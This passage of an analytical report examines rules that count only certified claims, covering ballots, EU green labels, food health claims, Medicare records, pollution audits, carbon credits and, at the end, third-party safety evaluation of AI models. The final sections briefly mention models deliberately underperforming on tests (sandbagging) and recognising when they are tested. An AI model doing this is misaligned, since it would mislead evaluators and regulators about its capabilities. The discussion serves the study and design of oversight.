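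Treating a missing ballot adversely does not penalize the voter. The audit tests the officials' announcement that a candidate won, and officials are responsible for keeping the ballots. When a ballot is missing, auditors have to examine more paper ballots, but the vote stays in the count unless a full recount replaces that count. *MERGE* applies the same method to paper ballots that the mail delays or loses. Under a strict postmark or receipt rule, voters could lose their votes because of these mail problems.

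The audit depends on a trustworthy paper record. Bañuelos and Stark call an audit "mere theater" without strong evidence that this record is accurate, and they recommend a separate check that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots. If the list of ballots contains more than people cast, they regard the excess as a sign of ballot-box stuffing or another serious problem that statistics cannot fix. Edmund Marshall's proposed check for surplus papers relied on the same warning sign. A risk-limiting audit would not have exposed the fraud in North Carolina, because the ballots were real paper and the machines could have counted them perfectly.

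| Requirement | Who certifies what | Valid votes it excludes | Fraud it stops or exposes | Another route to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postmark | The Postal Service certifies a date | Up to 14% of absentee ballots in part of one New York race; 24 ballots at issue in Nevada | Stops late voting; the RNC offered no evidence of fraud in Nevada | Arrival date and dated signature |
| Witness signature | An adult chosen by the voter certifies that the voter marked the ballot | Part of about 14,000 rejections in Wisconsin in April 2020 | Did not stop the North Carolina fraud, but helped expose it | Contacting the voter or witness |
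| Signed scanner tape | A poll manager and two witnesses certify a machine's totals | None so far; about 315,000 if unsigned tapes cancelled votes | Could reveal altered totals | Hand count, check-in records and custody records |
| Proof of citizenship | A records office certifies citizenship | 31,089 blocked applications in Kansas, nearly all from citizens | Stops some noncitizens; 39 had registered in 14 years | Sworn statement, hearing and licence records |
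| Handwritten date | Nobody; the voter supplies it | More than 10,000 ballots in Pennsylvania in 2022 | One known case, which death records could also reveal | Officials' record of arrival |
| Finding a sampled ballot in an audit | Auditors confirm that the paper matches the machine record | None; missing ballots lead to more checking | Exposes wrong counts, but not ineligible voters or false witnesses | Full hand count, if the paper is trustworthy |

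## Product and environmental regulation: true claims without a certificate

Sellers often have less freedom to make true claims than voters whose ballots lack a stamp, who can still tell anyone how they voted. Consumer law may forbid a seller to make a true claim until someone else has confirmed it. Such a ban goes further than a rule that officials count only certified claims, because shoppers cannot give any weight to a claim they never see.

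The law may require either a certificate or the regulator's own approval before a seller can make a claim. European law uses certificates for environmental labels and approval for health claims on food. A certifier checks a claim against published criteria, and a seller who finds one certifier too slow or expensive may be able to use another. A regulator is also independent of the seller, but the seller has nowhere else to apply, and the regulator may refuse a claim it accepts as true.

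### Environmental labels in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825*, which has applied since 27 September 2026, bans sustainability labels unless a public authority established them or they are based on a certification scheme. A sustainability label is any voluntary quality mark that promotes a product or business for its environmental or social characteristics. A scheme must publish its terms, admit every trader willing and able to meet them, and withdraw the label from traders who break them. An independent body must monitor compliance.

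The ban holds in all circumstances, so an authority need not show that a label misled anyone, and a seller cannot defend the label by proving that the product deserves it. Lawmakers said they wanted shoppers to be able to find products that are genuinely better for the environment, and honest traders to compete on equal terms. Another argument is that a quality mark suggests somebody has checked the product, so if nobody has, the mark misleads buyers about the checking even when the product is good.

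A plain sentence doesn't suggest this, and the directive regulates it less strictly. The table shows what would happen to five claims on a shampoo bottle.

| Claim | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The maker's own green-leaf quality mark, with no independent monitoring | Banned, even if the shampoo deserves it |
| "Eco-friendly", with no explanation | Banned unless the shampoo has the EU Ecolabel, an officially recognised equivalent or a relevant top rating under EU law |
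| "Made using only renewable energy" | Allowed without a certificate if it is accurate and the maker can support it |
| "Climate neutral by 2040" | Open to challenge unless an independent expert regularly checks a detailed public plan |
| "CO2 neutral certified", because the maker pays for emission cuts elsewhere | Banned, even with a certificate |

The last row is not a certified-only rule, because lawmakers consider the claim misleading even if it is certified. They decided that paying for emissions cuts elsewhere is not equivalent to reducing a product's own emissions.

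The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) explains how independent a certifier must be, though its views are preliminary and do not bind courts. A trader may own the scheme behind its label if rivals can join and a separate legal entity does the monitoring. The Commission also thinks that a label set up by a non-EU government needs a certification scheme behind it, although an EU government's label does not. An accurate label could therefore disappear from packaging because a non-EU government created it.

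Goods already on the shelves must comply too, but sellers can cover an offending label with a sticker, and authorities may take reasonable efforts into account.

### How much the figures on misleading claims show

Supporters of stricter rules often cite a 2020 study for the Commission. Mondaq's *The EU's New Green Claims Regime* reports that the study found 53.3% of the environmental claims it examined to be vague, misleading or unfounded, and 40% to be unsubstantiated.

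These figures show that shoppers had good reason to be sceptical, but they do not show that half the claims were false. "Good for nature" is too vague to be true or false, and a seller may have no evidence on file for a true claim. The figures also do not show how many true claims a certificate requirement would remove. Someone would have to investigate which of the unsubstantiated claims were true, much as the judge in New York used arrival dates to check unmarked ballots.

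The National Law Review's *Green Claims, Real Consequences* notes that the new rules apply to businesses of every size. The directive urges public authorities to make labels easier for small and medium-sized firms to get, but it neither exempts those firms nor limits what certifiers can charge. A small soap maker that cannot afford a certification scheme can still describe its soap accurately in words. Going without a logo that a hurried shopper might notice is a real disadvantage, but a much smaller one than losing the claim.

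### The proposal to verify claims in advance

The Green Claims Directive, which the Commission proposed in March 2023, would have gone much further. Personal Care Insights' *EU Green Claims Directive withdrawal threat sparks political backlash and NGO warnings* explains that accredited outside bodies would have had to verify voluntary environmental claims before companies used them in marketing. The soap maker's accurate claim would have needed a certificate too. A 2024 text from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, would have let countries exempt some public labelling schemes from these checks.

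In June 2025 the Commission announced that it meant to withdraw the proposal, which surprised Fortuna (2025), in *Commission moves to withdraw greenwashing proposal in another blow to Green Deal*. The largest group in the European Parliament had called the rules too burdensome, and the negotiators did not hold their final meeting. The Commission then said it had not yet withdrawn anything. A news report that Heins (2025) reposted in *EU Commission Clarifies Anti-Greenwashing Law Has Not Been Withdrawn* adds that the Commission would withdraw the proposal unless it exempted microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees and less than €2 million in revenue. There are about 30 million of them, or 96% of EU companies.

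Members of Parliament replied that they had already agreed to this exemption. The cost to the smallest firms therefore cannot fully explain why the proposal failed. The European Commission said in its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, that it would withdraw bills that lacked political support. Loyens & Loeff's *Green Claims Directive Set To Be Withdrawn, But Anti-greenwashing Rules Remain* (2026) reports that an annex lists the Green Claims proposal for withdrawal within six months, because national governments were unlikely to back it soon enough. Until then it remains formally pending. The Austrian business chamber WKÖ (2026), which has an obvious interest in the matter, welcomed the plan and said the law would have meant an enormous amount of extra work for retailers.

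Dropping the proposal spares sellers the cost of certificates but leaves them unsure what proof is enough. The law in force gives little detail on how a company should support a specific claim, and Gros (2026), in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*, concluded that companies would have no clear way to prove their claims. Mayer Brown's *The EU Directive On Empowering Consumers For The Green Transition* (2026) adds that several countries had not written the directive into national law by the date it applied, so a seller may face different rules in neighbouring markets.

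Lewis Silkin's *The Green Claims Directive Is Dead* (2026) suggests that silence may become the safest strategy for a company in this position, and gives the example of Lufthansa, which has renamed its "Green Fare" the "Impact Fare". The new name is harder to challenge but tells a passenger even less. True claims can therefore disappear even where no certificate is required, if sellers cannot tell what evidence a regulator will accept. An optional certificate that created a presumption in the seller's favour, as harmonised standards do for product safety, would reduce that risk and still let sellers without one make claims.

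### When the regulator must approve the claim

Under Regulation 1924/2006, sellers in the EU may make a health claim about a food only if the claim is already on a list of authorised claims. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the scientific evidence, but the European Commission and national governments decide together whether to authorise the claim.

The EU's first large list of permitted health claims, adopted in 2012, contained 222 claims. National governments had collected about 44,000 submissions, many of them duplicates, which officials condensed to around 4,600. The Commission set aside claims about plant substances because it could not decide how to judge evidence from traditional use. In April 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a German company that advertised saffron and melon extracts as improving mood and reducing stress. It held that sellers could not make such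 claims while the Commission's assessment was unfinished, unless transitional rules covered them. The assessment had already been delayed for more than a decade, and sellers had no other certifier to turn to.

In the *Dextro Energy* case, the regulator refused claims that its own scientists had accepted. Dextro Energy, a German company that makes glucose tablets, applied in 2011 to advertise that glucose contributes to normal energy metabolism, along with several similar claims. The Food Safety Authority found that the evidence established this effect. The Commission still refused in January 2015, because health authorities advise people to eat less sugar and the claims would encourage them to eat more. It considered adding conditions or warnings but decided that the claims would still confuse consumers. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2016, and the Court of Justice dismissed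 the company's appeal in 2017.

The Commission was reasonably concerned that people who read that glucose supports normal metabolism might conclude they should eat more of it. But the public cannot tell from its refusal whether the claim was true. Cheaper tests or more laboratories would not have helped the company either, because nobody disputed the science. If an institution wants people to be able to tell from its approvals and refusals whether claims are true, it should publish the scientific finding separately from the decision on whether to allow the claim. The EU does publish both, so a determined reader can find out why Dextro lost, but a shopper cannot learn this from the packet.

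### American disclaimers

American law moved in the opposite direction after *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999). Sellers of dietary supplements wanted to make four health claims, including that antioxidant vitamins may reduce the risk of certain cancers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed such claims only if they had "significant scientific agreement". It refused all four and declined to let the sellers add disclaimers.

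A federal appeals court held that this violated the constitutional protection of free speech, though the ruling did not require anyone to believe sellers' claims. Before banning a claim as potentially misleading, the FDA had to consider whether a disclaimer would fix the problem, for example by saying that the evidence was inconclusive. The court left room for a ban if the evidence against a claim outweighed the evidence for it, or if the FDA could show that a disclaimer would not work.

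Two nutrients show why both errors matter. In September 1992 the US Public Health Service advised women who could become pregnant to take folic acid daily, because it prevents serious defects of the brain and spine. The FDA did not let supplement labels carry that message until 1994. With antioxidants, caution was justified. A Finnish trial published in 1994 found 18% more cases of lung cancer among male smokers who took the antioxidant beta-carotene than among those who did not. A label that only called the evidence inconclusive would have protected those men poorly.

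After *Pearson*, the FDA created a category of qualified health claims, whose wording is meant to show shoppers how strong the evidence is. This resembles the discount described at the start of the report, except that shoppers have to work it out themselves.

Experiments suggest that disclaimers on health claims convey the strength of the evidence badly. FDA researchers Derby and Levy (2005), in *Effects of Strength of Science Disclaimers on the Communication Impacts of Health Claims*, showed people labels with different disclaimers and found that wording alone did not reliably convey how strong the evidence was. Letter grades worked better, but people took a claim graded B to be more certain than one with no grade, although the FDA reserves unqualified claims for the best evidence. Kapsak and colleagues (2008), in *Consumer Perceptions of Graded, Graphic and Text Label Presentations for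 Qualified Health Claims*, surveyed more than 5,000 American adults online and also found that respondents struggled to tell four levels of evidence apart. Grades helped, but some people read a low grade as a judgement on the quality or safety of the food.

These studies measured what people understood from a label, not what they later ate or whether it harmed them. They are evidence against leaving shoppers to decide how much to discount a claim. They are much less relevant to a regulator, whose staff can read the underlying research and decide how much weight it deserves.

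Blunter wording might work better, but it can conflict with the same constitutional protection. The FDA once proposed that a claim about green tea and cancer carry a statement that the agency did not agree with it. In 2012 a federal court in Connecticut found that the statement effectively negated the claim and told the FDA to reconsider the wording.

### Medicare payments without enough paperwork

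Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, processes over a billion claims a year in its traditional branch. It pays most of them without seeing the patient's records. Reviewers then take a random sample, ask for the records and check whether each payment met the rules. If the records are missing or incomplete, the payment counts as improper, even if the patient received the care on the bill.

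The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, estimated that 6.55% of this branch's payments, or $28.83 billion, were improper in fiscal year 2025. Insufficient documentation has accounted for roughly three-fifths of improper payments in recent years. At that share, it would account for about $17 billion of the 2025 total, or nearly 4% of all the branch's payments.

The agency warns that the rate does not measure fraud. The rate includes payments for real treatment when the doctor forgot to sign the note, and it may miss an invented visit backed by a convincing record. It can also include underpayments. Since 2021, federal accounting guidance has separated payments known to be wrong from "unknown" payments, which an agency cannot classify because it lacks the documents, but the headline figure still includes both.

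Most of these records are not third-party certificates, since the doctor who sends the bill usually writes the note. Home health care comes closer, because an agency that sends nurses to a patient's home needs a physician or, since 2020, another qualified practitioner such as a nurse practitioner to certify that the patient requires the care and document that a face-to-face meeting with the patient took place. For a time, Medicare also required a written explanation of how the meeting supported the certification.

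| Fiscal year | Improper payment rate for home health care |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 17% |
| 2014 | 51% |
| 2015 | 59% |
| 2019 | 12% |

Officials attributed the jump in 2014 mainly to the documentation of these meetings. Medicare dropped the written explanation for most patients from January 2015, and the rate fell over the following years, though training for physicians and agencies probably helped too. It is hard to believe that more than half of home health spending briefly became fraudulent. Like the Croydon voters, the nursing agencies had claims fail because someone else had not completed a form properly.

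The rule on records is useful because without it anyone could bill for imaginary visits. Reviewers could learn more from the same sample by contacting some of the patients whose records were incomplete. That would show how many undocumented services were real, which officials need to know to decide how strict the rule should be. It would cost more than reading files, and some patients would not remember a visit from a year ago.

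### The exemption for small organic farms

American organic law spares the smallest sellers the cost of certification. A farm normally needs a certificate from an accredited certifier to sell its produce as organic, but the Organic Foods Production Act of 1990 exempts farms with organic sales of no more than $5,000 a year. An exempt farm must still follow the organic production rules and keep records, and it can be fined for a false claim.

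The exemption makes sense because a certificate costs a small farm much more relative to its sales. The US Department of Agriculture puts the cost at a few hundred to several thousand dollars. A $750 fee would take 15% of the revenue of a farm with $5,000 in organic sales, but only 0.15% for one with $500,000. That hundredfold difference matters a great deal in the earlier cost model, where losses grow with the square of the certificate's cost.

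An exempt farm can call its carrots organic at a market stall, but it cannot use the official organic seal or describe them as certified. A soup company that buys the carrots cannot list them as an organic ingredient. A false claim therefore reaches only the farm's own customers, who can ask the farmer how the carrots were grown.

Congress set the $5,000 limit for the exemption in 1990 and has never raised it. That amount is worth over $12,000 in today's money, so the exemption now covers much smaller farms than it originally did. The limit can also discourage farms from selling more organic food. A farm that increases its organic sales from $5,000 to $5,500 earns another $500 but may then owe $750 for a certificate, so it might do better to sell the extra produce as non-organic.

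The EU's organic law offers a way to reduce this problem. It lets member states exempt shops that sell small amounts of unpackaged organic food directly to consumers, and one permitted test is whether certification would cost more than 2% of the shop's turnover from that food. Under this test, a shop facing a $750 fee would be exempt until those sales reached $37,500, and the limit would rise automatically if certifiers charged more.

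## Whether certifiers stay reliable when only their word counts

The exemptions in organic law deal with the price of a certificate, but a certified-only rule can also affect how carefully certifiers work. When certificates are optional, a claimant buys one mainly to convince people, and a certificate from a certifier known to be careless convinces nobody. When only certified claims count, the claimant needs a certificate whether or not anyone learns anything from it. A careless certifier can then keep its customers as long as the institution accepts its certificates, and may win more from rivals that refuse more often.

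### How little a certifier needs to reveal

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies certifiers that can find out a seller's quality and then choose how much to tell buyers. In some markets, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

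A version of the earlier illustration shows why. Quality again ranges evenly from 0 to 1, a single certifier can measure it at no cost, and the institution gives uncertified items no value. If the certifier publishes each item's exact quality, its best fee is 0.5. Half of the claimants pay, and the certifier earns 0.25 per item in the market. If it instead gives every applicant the same certificate, the institution can only value certified items at the average, 0.5. Every claimant will pay a fee just below that, because their items are worth nothing uncertified. The certifier then earns nearly twice as much, although its certificates no longer help the institution distinguish good items from bad ones.

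The outcome changes if the institution commits to giving uncertified items a fixed value *v*. The certifier then earns the most by passing every item with a quality of at least *v* and revealing nothing else. Passing a worse item would add less than *v* to the total value of certified items, while its owner could get *v* without a certificate.

| Fixed value of an uncertified item | Lowest quality the certifier passes | Fee | Certifier's income per item in the market |
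|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

In this example, the certified-only rule therefore produces the lowest possible standard, and a default weight makes the certifier stricter. But the default weight does this only if the institution overvalues the items that fail. At a default of 0.4, those items are worth only 0.2 on average. If the institution lowered the weight to match, the certifier would again earn most by passing everyone.

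Lizzeri's result is weaker when sellers can improve what they sell. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) explains that a certifier then has to reveal some information, or sellers have no reason to invest in quality. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) find that a certifier raises quality, though not to the level that full information would bring.

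An institution can also require a certifier to publish its results. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers that give pass-or-fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact test results confidential. The voluntary American Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label on large appliances gives the energy use and expected cost.

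Competition is another possible remedy, and Lizzeri shows that it can lead certifiers to reveal everything. But certifiers may also compete by being lenient, especially if the claimant chooses among them.

### Credit ratings before and after 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies selling bonds usually chose and paid the agencies. American regulators also relied on the ratings, for example by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated mortgage securities.

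In *Rating agencies in the face of regulation*, Opp, Opp and Harris (2013) model how such an advantage affects ratings. In their model, it always increases the volume of highly rated securities, but it can make ratings either more or less informative. If the advantage is large enough, the agency prefers to inflate its ratings and stops gathering information.

Suppose an agency rates 100 bonds, 60 of them sound, and spends 1 examining each. Investors trust a careful agency, so the issuer of a sound bond will pay 3 for a high rating. The regulatory advantage of a high rating adds *r* to what any issuer will pay. A careful agency earns 60(3 + *r*) − 100, or 80 + 60*r*. An agency that gives every bond a high rating without examining any loses investors' trust but still collects 100*r*. Inflating ratings pays better once *r* is above 2. A certified-only rule maximizes this advantage, since an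 item without a certificate is worth nothing.

Certifiers may stay honest to protect their reputations. *Intermediaries Revisited* notes that legal scholars usually expect reputation to make certifiers almost infallible if they deal with the market repeatedly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, summarise two less reassuring studies of rating agencies. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and that the gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an issuer-paid agency's ratings with an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies, and found that they differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

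In February 2013 the US government sued Standard & Poor's, alleging fraud in its ratings of mortgage-related securities between 2004 and 2007, as White recounts in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*. The agency settled in 2015. None of this separates the effect of the regulatory advantage from the effect of letting issuers choose and pay their rating agencies, which would create a conflict of interest even if no regulator used the ratings.

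The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and use other measures of creditworthiness. Bank regulators turned to formulas and, for foreign government debt, to country risk scores from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Investors could still use ratings as evidence. The change is not a clean test of whether ratings improve when regulators stop relying on them, because the same law exposed rating agencies to more legal liability and the financial crisis had already changed the market.

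### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues ran a much better test in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid an auditor, who was supposed to measure its emissions on three visits a year. The rules looked strict. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for false reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

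Prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480), but a full audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A random draw left 240 of them under the usual system and put 233 under new rules:

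- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

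Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at some of the plants under the usual system. They found that 59% of those plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, whereas auditors had reported that only 7% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

The table uses the paper's estimates for all pollutants. The last two rows are calculated from those estimates, assuming that auditors always passed readings that were truly within the limit.

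| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Share of excessive readings that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a reading auditors passed was truly within the limit | 66% | 92% |

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. They also raised the certificate's reliability from well below the 90% threshold used earlier to just above it.

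Some of the differences between the auditors' readings and the colleges' may be innocent. Pollution varies from day to day, and plants knew when an auditor was coming, so they could run more cleanly that day. But this does not explain why so many readings fell just below the limit, or why audit firms that worked under both systems reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new rules. Dishonesty was therefore not a fixed trait of certain firms, and a regulator could not have solved the problem just by licensing better ones.

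Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the usual system. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends partly on a few very high readings under the usual system, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if those readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for those just above it.

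The experiment cannot show which of the new rules mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. There is weaker evidence about two of them. Reported pollution levels jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, although no comparison group had the other rules without it. At plants under the usual system, auditors also reported more accurately after a recent backcheck. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on each other. Plants could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and checks alone would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

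The size of the effect may not carry over to other fields, because the usual system in Gujarat was so poor. The state adopted the reform slowly. The evaluation funder 3ie (2019) reports that the pollution board approved random allocation, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 but did not implement them until January 2015.

The plants needed an audit under both systems, so the experiment did not test whether uncertified claims should count. It does show that requiring a certificate, with severe penalties for not having one, can lead to many false certificates.

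### Carbon credits and questions nobody can measure directly

A carbon credit should represent one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, that a project has removed or kept out of the atmosphere. The project's developer estimates the reduction, a third-party auditor reviews the estimate, and a registry issues the credits. A developer cannot sell a reduction as a credit without going through this process, so the market works much like a certified-only rule.

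*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects that had issued 972 million credits, about a fifth of the world's total. It estimates that 812 million of these credits probably did not represent real reductions.

| Type of project | Estimated share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
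| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants | 68% |
| Avoiding deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆, an industrial gas | 16% |
| Distributing efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | 0% |
| Improved forest management in the United States | 0% |

The zeros are open to dispute because Probst and colleagues counted a project as having no reduction when the underlying studies found no statistically significant one, although a study can miss a small effect. Other choices inflate the overall estimate, which doesn't account for forests that later burn down or reductions that two projects both claim.

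Estimates for forests also depend heavily on the method. To estimate how much deforestation a project prevented, researchers must compare it with similar land that had no project. For the 26 projects that two research teams both studied, one team judged 10.5% of the credits to be real and the other 18.5%, and they often disagreed about individual projects. Across all the projects each team studied, the figures were 8% and 42%. The share is therefore very uncertain, but even the 42% estimate implies that most of the credits were not real.

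Even an honest auditor could approve many bad credits by correctly applying the rules, so auditors' incentives are only part of the problem. In the American forest programme, owners could earn credits by having more carbon on their land than the regional average. Many owners who joined had already harvested lightly for decades, so they earned credits without changing anything. Plants in Russia sharply increased their output of waste gases once they could earn credits for destroying those gases.

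Giles and Coglianese focus more on the auditors in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025). Their research covered 95 projects that earlier studies had found to overstate their benefits, all registered with Verra, the largest voluntary registry. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that 64% of Verra's active auditors had approved at least one of these projects. In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), Giles calls the findings "evidence of a structural problem with the auditing program".

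The 64% figure shows that the failures were not limited to a few bad firms, but it is not an error rate. If each auditor had approved 20 projects and 5% of all projects were bad, about 64% of auditors would have approved at least one bad project by chance. The researchers also chose projects that others had already criticised, so the sample cannot show how often auditors approve bad projects in general.

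Accounting Today's *Auditors fail in role of safeguarding carbon offsets* quotes the two researchers as saying that no measurement can prove that a reduction is permanent or would not have happened anyway, so auditors have to judge whether the developer's assumptions are credible. A critic replies in the article that buyers no longer depend on an auditor's yes or no, because separate ratings grade each project's risk on a scale. Discounting claims according to risk is better than counting only certified ones if the ratings are accurate. The rating firms would need to avoid the conflicts of interest that damaged credit ratings.

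The Gujarat reforms would help less here, because backchecks work best where a second certifier can measure the same thing. An engineering college could repeat a reading at the same chimney, but nobody can measure the forest that would have existed without the project. A cookstove project can come closer to a checkable measurement by metering fuel use, and the method that did so had the lowest risk of issuing too many credits.

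### Evaluators who need to be let back in

Outside evaluators of AI models depend on developers for access as well as money. In 2026 the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who has worked on laws about AI auditors, said some evaluators had told her they needed to be careful if they wanted developers to admit them again. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes her and reports her concern that evaluators avoid saying certain things to keep their access and contracts. The pressure she describes is similar to the one on Gujarat's auditors, though her second-hand remark does not prove that anyone changed a finding.

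Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the situation to bond ratings before 2008. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a shared pool, an idea the AI developer Anthropic has endorsed. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed an open letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. They also suggest that developers admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the developers' own safety staff.

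There is little experimental evidence for these proposals. Central payment worked in Gujarat as part of a package, and Duflo and colleagues expect that without random assignment, plants would still have shopped for a favourable auditor. A shared pool for AI evaluators would have the same weakness if developers still chose which evaluators to admit. Someone else would have to choose the evaluator, and the developer would have to give it access. The Gujarat experiment did not test editorial control or disclosure of conflicts of interest. Both seem sensible, but an evaluator with full control over its report may still soften it if it wants another contract.

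If several groups were admitted, they could backcheck one another by repeating some of each other's tests on the same version of the model. This would be easier if evaluators shared their results, as Siegel-Singh suggests, so that others can judge the quality of the work. The share of tests to repeat should depend on how many each evaluator runs. If each result has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked. An evaluator who misreports a single important test has only a 20% chance of having it checked, so a second team should probably repeat every test that could decide whether a developer may release a model.

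Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess a system only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests done only for show. The Gujarat results suggest both could be right. Requiring only a report encourages minimal work, but also funding rechecks gives evaluators a reason to do the work properly.

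Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for AI than for pollution. In 2010, 34 audit firms worked in the Gujarat sample, and any of them could measure the same standard pollutants. Evaluating an AI model may require specialists in fields as different as cybersecurity and mental health. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year when auditors need this kind of initial learning. If only one organisation can test for a particular danger, random assignment is impossible, so a regulator would need its own staff to repeat the tests.

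## Whether developers' safety evaluations can be certified

An AI model is harder to certify than a factory's emissions, which a pollution auditor in Gujarat checked by taking a reading at a chimney and comparing it with a legal limit. Even for an honest evaluator with secure funding, a test result supports a claim about an AI model's risk only if several conditions hold. The evaluator has to know exactly what the developer is claiming, and about which version of the model. It needs access to the model with and without safeguards, and good reason to think the tests drew out the model's full ability. The tasks have to measure the danger in question, and the developer has to have applied its own threshold to the results.

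### What a certifier has to establish

Small differences in wording can change what a certificate covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator who might report, after three weeks of testing, that it found no evidence the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A model that helps only some of the time, or only with familiar attacks, could still fit that description. If a regulator records the finding as "cannot help with cyberattacks", it has accepted a claim that nobody certified. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, advises policymakers to ask what a company is claiming, what it tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim.

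A safety certificate for one configuration of a model may be wrong about the one customers use, because developers keep many variants at once and can change how a model behaves without retraining it. Brundage and colleagues explain that relaxing a filter or giving the model a new software tool can alter the risk substantially. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a possible solution, in which secure hardware issues a certificate identifying the system that an auditor examined. A public registry would store the certificate, and customers could check that their answers came from the same system. This was still an open research problem in 2024.

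Developers' safety reports can also change. METR (2026), a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It promised another review if the public version changed enough to affect its opinion.

Whether an evaluator should test a model with its safeguards depends on the claim. If the developer claims that the model lacks a dangerous ability, the evaluator needs a version without safeguards, because a model may refuse to do something it is able to do. If the developer claims that its safeguards stop people from using the ability, the evaluator needs the exact safeguards that will be in place at launch. In September, Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to their *System Card* (2026). Fable, the version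 for general use, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so tests of Fable alone would reveal little about what Mythos can do.

Even with full access, testers may underestimate a model because they write poor instructions or give it too little time or the wrong tools. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, notes that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests sometimes find that small changes in the prompt make a surprising difference. A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists among the limitations the possibility that its models have stronger hidden capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believes.

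A test can also have little to do with the danger it is meant to measure. The Frontier Model Forum says that a test of knowledge about pathogens might measure the ability to make a biological weapon or only a general grasp of microbiology. Hacking competitions may reward skill at puzzles more than skill at real attacks. Repeating the test would give the same score without revealing the problem, so an expert on the danger has to examine the test's design.

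Finally, the certifier has to compare the result with the developer's threshold, which may have changed. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes sections on updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A certificate should therefore name the versions of both the threshold and the model.

If an evaluator has a 5% chance of getting each of the six requirements wrong, and the mistakes are independent, there is about a 26% chance that at least one is wrong. To keep that chance below 10%, the evaluator would need an error rate below about 1.7% on each requirement. Some mistakes would not change the conclusion.

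### Why absence is harder to show than presence

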